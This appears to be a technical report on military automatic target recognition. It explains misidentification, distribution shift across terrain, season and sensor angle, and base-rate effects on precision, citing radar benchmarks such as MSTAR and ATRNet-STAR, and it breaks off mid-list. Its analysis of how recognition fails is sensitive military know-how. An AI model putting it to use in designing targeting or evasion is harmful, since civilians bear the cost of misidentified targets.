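# Autonomous targeting across cultures and environments: how well target recognition holds up, and how misidentification could be tested

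## How target recognition systems work and what counts as misidentification

Target recognition software finds and classifies possible military targets in data from cameras, radars and other sensors. Engineers call the field automatic target recognition, and it is decades older than the current wave of AI. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces its radar branch back to 1978, when the first satellite with an imaging radar went into orbit. Early systems relied on physical models of how objects scatter radar waves, or on features that engineers picked by hand. Current systems mostly learn from labelled examples collected in particular places, seasons and wars, and armies then use the software somewhere else.

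The error that matters most here is misidentification, which means treating a person or object as a lawful target when it is not, or as a different target from what it is. Labelling a lorry full of refugees as a troop carrier is a misidentification. So is reporting a friendly tank as an enemy one, even if the software gets the model of tank right. Overlooking a tank is a different error, called a miss, which may get soldiers killed. If a bomb hits the correct building and also kills the family next door, there was no misidentification, and the law deals with those deaths under its rule on proportionality.

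### From one frame to an attack

Suppose a drone films a road with a thermal camera. Each frame reaches the software as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, together with the drone's position, its altitude, the time and perhaps a laser reading of the distance to the ground. Schachter's textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes the standard design, in which two programs run in sequence. A prescreener scans the whole frame and picks out patches that differ from their surroundings. A classifier then discards the patches that look like clutter (a hot patch of ground, an opening between two trees) and labels the rest.

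A target the prescreener drops can't be recovered later, so it is tempting to pass on a long list of candidates. Schachter compares two prescreeners that both catch 95% of targets, one by passing on 8 patches per frame and the other by passing on 64. The longer list gives the classifier 56 more chances per frame to mistake something harmless for a target.

Labels run from coarse to fine: vehicle, tracked vehicle, tank, T-72. Each has a confidence score, such as 0.8 for "tank", and the scores for all the classes at one level add up to 1. The software can only divide this total among the classes its designers gave it, so a milk lorry that isn't rejected as clutter gets a military label unless they included a class for "other" or "non-target".

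Someone also has to set a threshold, the score above which the software reports a target. Lowering the threshold makes the software report more of the real targets, but also more things that aren't targets. Schachter points out that a system can detect every target by flagging every pixel, so the number of targets found means little on its own. A threshold that worked on the test data may not work on new data.

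The system produces a short report giving the object's place in the image and on the map, its labels and their scores. With a decision support system, this report serves as a nomination, a proposal to attack the object, which analysts, legal advisers and commanders then accept or reject. Project Maven, an American programme that labels objects in drone video and satellite images for analysts, feeds this kind of process.

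Once someone activates an autonomous weapon system, it selects and attacks targets based on the match, without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, stresses in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that the user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

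Israel's Harpy is a clear case. It flies to an assigned area, circles, compares any radar emissions it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) contrasts it with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets by camera. The pilot normally allocates a target to each bomb. The manufacturer says the user's own policy determines whether the bomb may attack something else when it cannot find that target. A later upgrade might let the bomb pick the substitute automatically. The same product can therefore fall into either category, depending on its version and the user's policy.

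Most of the public evidence on misidentification concerns decision-support software. Sari finds that most of the software now automating parts of target selection is of this kind. According to the ICRC, autonomous weapons have so far mostly attacked missiles, radars and warships, generally where no civilians are present. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) was still writing "if developed" about autonomous weapons that target people. The best-known possible exception is the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, which a United Nations panel reported was used against retreating forces in Libya in 2020. Sari notes that the panel's account does not establish that the drone carried out the whole selection process on board.

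Evidence from decision support needs care when applied to autonomous weapons. A count of wrongful strikes combines the software's mistakes with those of the people who checked its output, who may have caught many of its errors or approved them. Human checking does not guarantee safety either. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, warn that decision support may significantly increase civilian deaths even with humans in charge.

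### Light, heat and radar

An ordinary camera records reflected light. It captures colour and texture, but it needs daylight or a lamp, and camouflage paint works against it. Dark vehicles seen from above blend into shadows.

A thermal camera records the heat that objects give off, so it works at night. Vehicles rarely appear in the image as one clean shape. The engine may glow while much of the hull matches the temperature of the ground, exhaust can heat the soil nearby, and smoke may hide part of the vehicle or look like part of it.

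Imaging radar, usually synthetic aperture radar (SAR), sends out its own microwaves and builds a picture from the echoes. It works day and night and in nearly all weather. But the picture is grainy and geometrically distorted, and its bright spots mark surfaces that reflect microwaves well, which may have little to do with what a person would see. Zhou and colleagues caution that methods developed for ordinary photographs do not always transfer to radar without adaptation.

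The same tank thus has three different appearances, and each depends on different circumstances, such as the angle of the sun, the hour of the night or the radar's viewing angle. Engineers use the term "operating conditions" for the states of the target, surroundings and sensor during a system's training, testing or use.

### Objects, people and roles

Tanks are among the easiest targets for recognition software. Few civilian objects share their shape, and an enemy tank is a military objective by its nature, wherever it is. Misidentification becomes more likely when fighters use civilian vehicles. The ICRC observes that a weapon triggered by the signature of a military submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, while one that targets utility trucks repurposed by soldiers carries a high risk of hitting similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

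With enough pixels, software can also establish that a warm upright shape is a person, and perhaps what that person is holding. Schachter mentions a programme called Dismount Identification Friend or Foe (a "dismount" is a person on foot), in which people counted as identified once the software determined that they were carrying large weapons rather than planks or farm tools. That is a technical achievement, but it does not establish whether someone is a friend or foe, because guards and hunters also carry weapons. Other systems could match a face to a named individual or pick out everyone with some visible characteristic. Conn and colleagues give the example of all people wearing glasses.

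Other systems infer a person's role from behaviour. They use a pattern of life, a record of the person's movements, contacts and habits, which may come from phone data as well as images. The output is a judgement such as "probably belongs to an armed group". This is the hardest of the three tasks because the system has to recognise a legal status, which no sensor records.

*Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty on the conduct of war between states, requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants at all times and to direct operations only against military objectives. It protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", and in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian.

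The treaty defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or certain related groups, so there is no list of civilian features for software to learn. In wars against armed groups, the ICRC's legal casebook distinguishes fighters from people who take no direct part in the fighting, or no longer do, and that depends on what someone is doing and why. For example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected if he wants to sell them for personal gain, but if he steals them to help the enemy, he is a lawful target for as long as he takes part. A camera over the base would record the same theft in both cases. Status can also change within seconds, and a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may produce sensor readings similar to those of a soldier about to shoulder one.

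The treaty requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack, so that their status is visible. Where the nature of the fighting makes that impossible, they must at least carry their arms openly during the engagement and while visibly deploying for it. Irregular fighters have no uniforms or marked equipment and live or move among civilians, so they show few such signs between engagements. The software has to use proxies, which are measurable features that stand in for the legal ones.

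Proxies have some value. A man who visits a rocket launch site before every launch is more likely than his neighbours to be a fighter, but the software measures the visits, and the taxi driver who brings him makes the same ones. Someone has to establish how well the proxy tracks the legal category, and the usual method does not work here. In a field trial with tanks, engineers can fit each vehicle with a GPS transponder to record which vehicle was where, though even then Schachter prefers to call the resulting labels expert opinion. No transponder indicates membership of an armed group. If intelligence analysts supply the labels, the software learns to reproduce their judgements, including their mistakes, and a test against the same labels cannot reveal those mistakes.

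### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical example, a system examines 10,000 vehicles spread over 100 square kilometres. We know which vehicles are real targets, and there are 100 of them.

| | Flagged as target | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real targets | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Non-targets | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of real targets that the system flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged vehicles that are real targets, here 90 out of 288, or 31%, so more than two thirds of the vehicles on the target list are not targets. Precision is this low, despite the high detection rate and low false alarm rate, largely because the base rate, the share of real targets among everything examined, is only 1%.

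The system also produces about two false alarms per square kilometre. Engineers like this measure partly because it doesn't require them to know the total number of non-targets. Vehicles can be counted, but in open country nobody can say how many rocks, bushes and warm patches of ground the software could have mistaken for targets. However, confirming a rate as low as 0.001 per square kilometre would mean establishing what was on the ground across an area nearly the size of Connecticut, which Schachter calls infeasible. The terms are also easy to confuse. Schachter uses "probability of false alarm" for the share of non-targets flagged, and "false alarm rate" for counts per square kilometre, per image or per unit of time, so a published rate is close to meaningless without its unit.

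Accuracy, the figure that press releases tend to quote, is in its simplest sense the share of all decisions that were right. For the system in the table, that is 90 plus 9,702 out of 10,000, or 97.9%. A system that flagged nothing would score 99%. A system that missed all 100 targets and flagged 108 civilian vehicles would score the same 97.9% as the one in the table.

An accuracy figure may also come from a test that included only military targets. Engineers often report how many known targets received the correct label, such as tank, truck or armoured personnel carrier. This shows whether the software confuses a tank with a truck, but not how often it would label a school bus a personnel carrier. Results also depend on the scoring rules. If a military truck is on the target list and the software flags the civilian version of the same truck, testers can count that as a correct detection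 or a false alarm. Schachter describes a third option, a "don't care" class whose detections don't affect the score. Unless testers count the detection as a false alarm, the results won't show an error that could kill civilians.

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of all the vehicles that a well-calibrated system scores at 0.8, about eight in ten should be targets. The table doesn't include scores, but if the 288 flagged vehicles had an average score of 0.8, about 230 of them should have been targets. Only 90 were, so an analyst who trusted those scores would greatly overestimate how many of the flagged vehicles were targets.

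Schachter says a score can be treated as a probability only with restrictions. The estimates often assume that all target classes are equally common and that the training data are in some sense representative of what the system will encounter. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it encounters in use, makes the second assumption false, yet the scores may be just as high as before.

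## Theory: why new conditions and rare targets raise the error rate

Distribution shift comes in several kinds, which affect different performance figures. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) sorts them by which of four distributions differ between the training data and the data in use. Let X be the sensor data about an object and Y what the object really is, such as a fighter or a civilian. P(X) describes how often each sort of sensor data turns up, and P(Y) how common fighters and civilians are. P(X|Y) describes how members of one class appear to the sensor, and P(Y|X) gives the chance that something with a given appearance is a fighter.

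### Inputs, proportions and meaning

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, P(Y|X), stays the same. Snow, for example, whitens the ground and breaks up outlines, but a vehicle that looks like a snow-covered T-72 is still a T-72. The shift can raise the error rate because the software hasn't learned the right answer for every possible image. It has learned it only for images like those in its training data, and it extrapolates to the rest.

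In prior probability shift, the proportions of the classes, P(Y), change while the appearance of each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. Suppose an army tests its software near a front line, where one vehicle in five is military, and then flies it over a city, where one in a thousand is. If each tank and each lorry looks as it did before, the detection rate and the false alarm rate stay the same, but precision falls sharply. The scores also lose their calibration, because a score of 0.8 that was about right near the front is far too high in the city. González and colleagues warn that an unchanged P(X|Y) is hard to achieve in practice, or even to check.

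Concept shift is a change in the link between appearance and status, so that the same sensor data has a different right answer. Men who carry rifles along a road at dawn may mostly be militia in one district and herders guarding their animals in the next. A sharper camera doesn't help, because the error doesn't come from poor images. This problem is rare with tanks, but it is probably the most worrying kind of shift with irregular fighters.

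A move to a new war usually brings all three at once, and the definitions become unreliable just where an army would want to use them. If the training data contain no snow, P(Y|X) for a snowy image is undefined in those data, so there is no answer to whether the link between image and label has changed. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove this and propose a repair. Their method pairs each new input mostly with similar training inputs and measures how far the labels differ within the pairs. That quantity always exists, but estimating it requires labelled data from the new place.

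### Background cues and confident errors

Machine-learning software picks up whatever separates the classes in its training data. If every tank in the training images stood on grass and every lorry on tarmac, the software could tell them apart by the ground about as well as by the vehicles themselves.

Shaya (2026) tested whether a network could identify vehicles from the background alone in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* The први dataset was MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicle types on which modern networks score about 99%. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the thin frame of ground that remained. It named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer set with 40 civilian vehicle types and several kinds of scene, it was correct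 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

These results show that the background contains enough information to identify the vehicle, but not that a network trained on whole images relies on it. Tests on scenes absent from training give better evidence. On those scenes, a network trained on whole images scored 22.8% and one trained on the vehicle alone scored 30.8%, so training with the background made recognition worse. But 30.8% is still far below the roughly 95% that the vehicle-only network scored on familiar scenes. By this measure, background cues account for some of the failure, but not most of it.

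An ordinary benchmark won't reveal that a network is using the background as a shortcut. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) points out that MSTAR's images share correlated backgrounds, so a network can rely on ground clutter without lowering its score. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) finds that such a network learns one shared rule for all the training examples that fit the shortcut and fits the exceptions more or less one by one. A small disturbance to the input flips its answer far more often on the exceptions. On Waterbirds, a standard test in which photographs of water birds and land birds usually have matching backgrounds, accuracy in the worst group rose from 57.3% to 80.8% after Kumar rebalanced the training data.

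A classifier's confidence score gives little warning of these errors. A score of 0.95 for "tank" reflects how far the image lies on the tank side of the boundaries between classes, not how far it lies from the training data. A strong background cue, such as grass, can therefore produce a high score whatever object is in the image. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), a study of language models, reports a similar problem in software meant to detect unfamiliar inputs. Many such detectors fail when a strong shortcut is present, because the model stays confident in its wrong answer.

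Checking whether new images look familiar to the network doesn't reliably predict its accuracy either. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) compared 50 trained networks on several sets of radar targets. The share of familiar-looking images correlated significantly with accuracy on only one set, and that correlation was weak.

Calibration under shift has improved somewhat for ordinary photographs. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in all the designs they tested. But recent networks started out underconfident on familiar data, so moderate shift brought some of them closer to good calibration. Rescaling the scores using labelled familiar data worked well on that kind of data. For one recent network, however, every rescaling method they tried made calibration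 worse than no correction under the two most severe levels of image corruption.

### Pooled accuracy

In an invented example, a system identifies 64% of vehicles correctly in clear weather and 28% in snow. If a tenth of the test images contain snow, its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 64 + 0.1 × 28, or about 60%. An army then uses the system through a winter in which 80% of the images contain snow, and accuracy falls to 0.2 × 64 + 0.8 × 28, or about 35%. It falls because the share of snowy images has risen, although the system performs as well as before in each kind of weather. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies this change in the mixture as sub-population shift.

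It is hard to remedy this by reporting each condition separately, because there are so many conditions. *Operating condition modeling for ATR fusion assessment* (Kahler, Blasch and Goodwon, 2007) groups operating conditions under sensor, environment, target and algorithm training, each with its own subdivisions. Five terrains, four seasons, three times of day and three sensors make 180 combinations. A test with 500 images of real targets would have an average of fewer than three images for each combination.

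Pooling can also mislead a buyer who is choosing between systems, because the one that scores best in the home test may not be the safest choice elsewhere. Across many datasets, models that score higher at home also score higher elsewhere, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this pattern can result from averaging. Within the shifted data, the paper identifies coherent subsets, sometimes more than half of the total, in which models with higher home accuracy did worse. MIT LIDS's summary of that work, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average there looked fine.

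Many robustness benchmarks would not reveal this problem. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* audited leading datasets and found that in most of them, background cues don't change in a way that would hurt a model relying on them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a military version of the problem. Engineers train a weapon on data from many climates but field-test it only in temperate Europe, adjusting it after each trial. The adjustments fit the weapon more closely to European conditions, and it may get worse in the tropics even though its training data included them.

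### Precision when targets are rare

A test with known targets measures the chance that the system flags someone, given that the person is a fighter. The analyst looking at a flag needs the reverse, the chance that the person is a fighter, given the flag. Bayes' rule converts one into the other. Call the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false alarm rate f. Among everyone the system examines, the share who are fighters and get flagged is d × b. The share who are civilians and get flagged is f × (1 − b). Precision is the first as a share of both together:

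precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

If 500 people in a population of 100,000 are fighters, b is 0.5%. With a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the system flags 450 fighters and 995 civilians, so its precision is 31%. The system in the earlier vehicle example had about the same precision with twice the false alarm rate, because its targets were twice as common.

Now suppose the system moves somewhere new, and its detection rate drops to 70% while its false alarm rate rises to 3%.

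| Rates | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As tested: d = 90%, f = 1% | 450 | 995 | 31% |
| Only detection falls: d = 70%, f = 1% | 350 | 995 | 26% |
| Only false alarms rise: d = 90%, f = 3% | 450 | 2,985 | 13% |
| Both change: d = 70%, f = 3% | 350 | 2,985 | 10% |

Nearly all of the fall in precision comes from the higher false alarm rate. Its rise of two percentage points matters more than the 20-point fall in detection because it applies to 99,500 civilians rather than 500 fighters. Written as odds, the formula gives the ratio of fighters to civilians among flagged people as (d / f) × (b / (1 − b)), so tripling f cuts that ratio to a third, whatever the values of d and b. To reach a precision of 90% with these 500 fighters and the original detection rate, the system could flag only about 50 of the 99,500 civilians, a false alarm rate of 0.05%.

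Worse, the change in error rates can mislead anyone who counts flags to estimate enemy strength. In the example, the number of flagged people rises from 1,445 to 3,335, although the area still holds 500 fighters. González and colleagues give the standard correction, which subtracts the false alarm rate from the flagged share and divides the result by the difference between the detection and false alarm rates. This works if the rates are right. Someone who applied it here with the old rates would estimate about 2,600 fighters and mistake the software's loss of accuracy for an enemy build-up.

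The same base-rate arithmetic applies to systems that don't use machine learning. In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Iraq classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. The US Army had deployed the Patriots expecting heavy missile attacks. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the first 30 days brought 41,000 aircraft flights and nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter. A Pentagon task force put the ratio at about 4,000 friendly objects for each hostile one. If the system had misclassified one flight in a thousand, it would have reported 41 false missiles alongside nine real ones. The base rate was only part of the cause, because the Tornado's identification signal also failed to reach the battery and the crew lacked much of their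 communications equipment.

### An opponent who hides and adapts

Irregular fighters make almost every term in the formula worse. They are rare, which lowers b, and there are few of them in the training and test data, which makes d uncertain. If analysts have 20 confirmed fighters and the software flags 18 of them, the measured detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. That interval is too wide to distinguish the first row of the table from the second.

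Fighters also look like civilians to a sensor. If the software relies on a feature such as travelling at night, then the more civilians share that feature, the closer f, the share of civilians flagged, gets to d, the share of fighters flagged. Moving the threshold doesn't fix this, because a stricter threshold drops fighters and civilians together. In the extreme case where fighters and civilians produce identical data, d equals f and precision equals the base rate. The software would still give each person a score, but its flags would be no more accurate than picking people at random.

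Labels for armed groups rest on analysts' judgement and will sometimes be wrong. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when wrong labels combine with many irrelevant features, models that are more accurate in the setting they were trained for can be less accurate elsewhere. A model that fits the flawed labels more closely may therefore do worse in a new place.

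Finally, fighters can adapt by dropping a type of vehicle or a habit once they work out that it draws attention. Civilians, who may not know that it matters or may have no alternative, carry on as before. The detection rate then falls while the false alarm rate stays the same. If d in the example falls from 90% to 20% and f remains at 1%, the system flags 100 fighters and the same 995 civilians, for a precision of 9%. This is concept shift, but here the software's own success helped to cause it.

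Rerunning the original test would not reveal the change, because the old recordings show the old behaviour and the system would score 90% on them again. A test sample supports conclusions about the population it came from, but when the opponent responds to the system, the relevant population does not exist until the system is in use. More recordings from before the change would only make the estimate of the system's earlier performance more precise.

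Even without new tactics, an opponent can exploit the conditions already on the list. The testers in the snow example chose a mixture of 90% clear weather and 10% snow, but in war the opponent can influence that mixture. If movement in snow attracts less attention, fighters will move in snow. The relevant figure is therefore the 28% for the worst condition rather than the 60% average.

*On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) describes earlier theoretical work on a version of this game, in which an adversary picks the conditions at every step but may use only blends of conditions from a fixed list. Accuracy on a blend is a weighted average, so it can't fall below the accuracy in the worst listed condition, and a test that covered the whole list would provide a guaranteed minimum. Real opponents can choose conditions that aren't on the list. Arthur Holland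 Michel, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research whom Brookings quotes, expects battlefield data always to vary more than the limited samples used to build and verify autonomous systems.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

When labels from the new place are missing, the system's outputs there may indicate how well it performs. Researchers are actively studying this, and some of their results are impressive.

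Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, used 71 radar recordings made at sea off Yantai, China, over about three days. They trained a detector on one recording and tried to predict its error rate on each of the other 70 without labels, then repeated this with seven other detectors. The simplest method treats average confidence as accuracy, so an average of 0.9 implies an error rate of 10%. Its predictions were off by 32 percentage points on average, with low and high error rates weighted equally, and they mostly underestimated the error rate. The researchers' method measures how much the detector's outputs would have to change to become definite labels in the same proportions as the training data. If a detector trained on 10% targets reports 40%, it is probably making errors. This method was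 off by about 2 points when the detectors separated targets from clutter, and by about 6 points when they distinguished five classes.

The method assumes, though, that the true proportions haven't changed. That may be reasonable for one stretch of sea over three days, but it doesn't hold between a front line and a city. Rare targets create a further problem, because the method predicts the overall error rate, not precision. In the example with 500 fighters, the shift raises the share of people the system makes wrong decisions about from 1.0% to 3.1%, and lowers precision from 31% to 10%. An estimate that is typically off by 2 points could barely detect that 2.1-point rise in the error rate.

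Other methods make different assumptions about why the data has changed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, studied software that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded listening can drop because people listen less, or because a database fault replaces their activity with zeros. One estimator was almost exactly right when behaviour had changed, but worse than assuming no change when the cause was a fault. A second estimator showed the opposite pattern. When both causes were present, both estimators did worse than assuming no change. The same confusion can affect a pattern of life built from phone data, because a phone may go silent when its owner is hiding or when the local mast has lost power.

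Another approach compares several models and treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that this worked across a wide range of networks and datasets, but did not claim that it always works. Models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, and so agree on a wrong answer. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) therefore adds a second, broadly trained model as outside evidence. That seems sensible for vehicles, but for irregular fighters the outside model would need information about who belongs to which group, which general image data don't contain.

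No method can guarantee a correct estimate of a system's accuracy under all conditions if it works only from sensor data and the software's outputs. Two towns could produce identical sensor data even though the armed men at the crossroads belong to an insurgent group in one and are guarding a market in the other. The software would give identical outputs in both, so the method would have to predict the same accuracy for both, and it would be wrong about at least one. *ALSA* (2025), whose method stayed within 10 points of the true accuracy on its benchmarks, acknowledges this limit. Label-free estimates could still serve as an alarm, because low estimated accuracy is a good reason to stop using a system, but a high estimate is weak grounds for trusting it.

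### Where the theory stops

A system will not necessarily do worse in a new place. Leest and colleagues stress that the size of a shift doesn't determine the harm, because a small change in something the model relies on can do more damage than a large change in something it hardly uses. Some shifts help. For example, vehicles may stand out better on bare desert than in the wooded country where engineers collected the training data. Precision also rises when targets are more common. If fighters made up 5% of the population instead of 0.5%, the system in the example, with its original rates, would have a precision of 83%.

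Broad training data can also reduce the shift, because conditions such as snow are no longer new to a model that has trained on them. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier findings that larger models with more training data tend to be more accurate and better calibrated on unfamiliar data. The radar evidence is less encouraging so far. Shaya repeated the background tests with SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It picked up more from the background than the network pretrained on photographs did, and it scored 16.8% on new scenes. But this was only one model with one training recipe, and 180,000 images is small by the standards of photographic datasets, so the result doesn't show that scale can't help.

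Broader training data helps most with covariate shift. When the same appearance means different things in different places, more images only add examples of the ambiguity, unless the system also receives information that separates the cases. The formula gives the precision for any pair of detection and false alarm rates, but the theory doesn't supply the rates themselves, which have to be measured for the particular place and season.

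## Experiments across terrain, weather, season and sensor angle

A controlled experiment can measure some of those rates. Engineers train the software on images from one set of conditions, test it on new images from the same conditions, then test it again with one condition changed. The difference between the two scores shows how much the change reduces recognition performance.

### MSTAR and its two-degree test

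MSTAR, a collection of radar images, has been the main benchmark for radar target recognition since the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released it in the late 1990s. Its ten vehicle types include a T-72 tank, a ZIL-131 lorry and a bulldozer. The vehicles stood on grass, and each is centred in its image. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of all studies in the field still rely on MSTAR.

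Under MSTAR's standard operating conditions, researchers train a network on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test it at 15°. The depression angle is how far below the horizontal the radar looks. Extended operating conditions involve a bigger change between training and testing, most often a test at 30° or 45°.

At 15°, modern networks get about 99% right. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) reports average accuracy across published methods of 98.15% at 30° and 76.32% at 45°. One method scored only 68.58% at 30° and 36.32% at 45°. The fall at 45° is worse than it looks, because the 30° and 45° tests use only three vehicle types: a self-propelled howitzer, a scout car and an anti-aircraft gun. Guessing would get a third of the answers right, compared with a tenth in the ten-type test.

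The good results at 30° come from tests on very few vehicles. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) compares two networks on 1,151 images at that angle. They scored 96.35% and 98.44%, or 42 and 18 errors. But the images show only four vehicles, one of each type, and all four were also in the training images. The test therefore doesn't show how well either network would recognise a different T-72 with other equipment bolted on. *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) reports 94.01% for another network at 30°.

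A score of 99% under standard conditions therefore proved little, because the radar had moved by only two degrees between training and test, and the ground was much the same. As Shaya recounts, researchers warned about the shared ground as early as 2004. When a later team blanked out the ground around the vehicles, a trained network's accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, nearly as low as when they blanked out the vehicle instead (27%). This somewhat exaggerates the network's reliance on the ground, because the network had not been trained on images with blank ground. In a fairer test, another team replaced the ground in the test images with ground from elsewhere, and accuracy still fell to between 50% and 60%.

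### Changing one condition at a time

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. The public release holds about 97,000 distinct images. They then trained ten recognition methods and changed one condition at a time. Random guessing among the 40 types would be correct 2.5% of the time.

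| What changed | Training images | Test images | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | All conditions | All conditions | 96.4% | 76.4% |
| Radar frequency band | X band | Ku band | 89.2% | 60.9% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | One setting | Three other settings | 84.6% | 49.0% |
| Depression angle | 15° | 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1% | 21.8% |
| Surroundings | Sandstone, bare soil | City, factory, woodland | 33.6% | 12.9% |
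| Direction the vehicle faces | One sixth of the circle | The rest of the circle | 29.0% | 14.9% |

An army can choose its radar's band and polarisation, and changing these lowers recognition scores relatively little. It can often choose the depression angle too, by flying differently. It cannot control which way an enemy lorry is parked, or whether it is parked among trees, and those changes lower even the best method's score by more than 60 points.

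Shaya's results rule out the smaller training set as the main cause of the drop, though it could in principle contribute. The surroundings test has 19,584 training images and the matched test has 68,091. The network that scored only 22.8% on new scenes had the same 19,584 images to draw on. It scored 96.8% on unseen images from the sandstone and bare soil, so it had enough data to learn the vehicles, but learned them only as they look on open ground.

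Woodland was the hardest setting. Seven of the ten methods scored below 7% there, worse than random guessing among the 11 vehicle types present. Radar echoes from nearby trees can overlap a vehicle's own echoes in the image. In the factory, buildings and roadside trees cast radar shadows that hid parts of vehicles.

No method did well in every condition. SARATR-X, the pretrained radar model, scored highest in matched conditions, at 96.4%, but only 19.5% in new surroundings. HDANet, a network that also learns to separate the vehicle from its background, scored highest in new surroundings, at 33.6%, although several methods beat its 89.1% in matched conditions. The method that came last in matched conditions did best when vehicles faced a new direction. A buyer who chose by the matched score would have picked SARATR-X, which four of the other nine methods beat in new surroundings.

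### How far the angle can drift

Zhou and colleagues explain that even a small change in viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly. To measure the effect on recognition, Shaya trained each network on 230 images per vehicle type from ATRNet-STAR, taken at one, two or three depression angles, then tested it at an angle not used in training. Accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90% at the training angles. At new angles, it averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°.

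Covering more angles didn't help when the total number of images stayed fixed. A network trained only at 30° scored 71.0% at 45°. When Shaya replaced half of its training images with ones taken at 15°, it scored 63.9%, because it had lost images from the most useful angle. A much larger collection at every angle might change the result, but Shaya didn't test that.

These losses are far larger than those on MSTAR, where changing the sensor angle from 17° to 30° lowered accuracy by a few points. Forty civilian vehicles in five settings are harder to tell apart than four military ones on grass, so a drop measured on one collection may not match the drop on another. An army that wants to know how a 15° change will affect its system has to test the system on the vehicles it expects to find.

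Gaps in a reference library cause a more worrying error. In another experiment, Shaya trained the network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, and of ten other types at 15° only. Accuracy at 60° on those ten types was 9.0%. When the network had no 60° training images of any of the 40 types, accuracy at that angle had been 22.4%, so adding them for most types made recognition worse for the rest. The network misidentified 89.5% of the ten types' images as one of the 30 types it had been trained on at 60°. It had apparently learned to assign any image that looked like a 60° image to one of those 30 types.

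All 40 types were civilian, but the same thing could presumably happen with a library that covers an enemy's vehicles from every angle and the local lorries from only a few. Shaya calls the errors confident, although the experiment reports only which label the network chose, not its score, and the network had no "unknown" label.

Because the radar's angle is always known, Shaya suggests having the software compare it with the closest angle in the image library for each candidate type, and pass the case to an analyst if the gap is large. This simple safeguard seems well worth adding and doesn't require a better network. It wouldn't help with the direction a vehicle faces, which the software has to work out from the image.

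### Aircraft at new airports and in winter

The most useful public test of how season affects recognition is *Generalization in deep learning-based aircraft classification for SAR imagery* (Pulella, Sica and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center and the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. It used 60 images of five airports, taken between 2015 and 2019 by the radar satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X. Experienced operators marked 2,334 aircraft by hand, and the study used the 1,614 belonging to the four most common types as targets. The non-targets were the other eight aircraft types and patches of background, many containing man-made objects.

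In the easiest test, the researchers split the images at random, about 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, so that every condition could appear in training. They then held out one condition at a time:

- all the images of one airport;
- all the images of a single airport taken at incidence angles of 40° to 45° (the incidence angle is measured from the vertical), leaving out snow;
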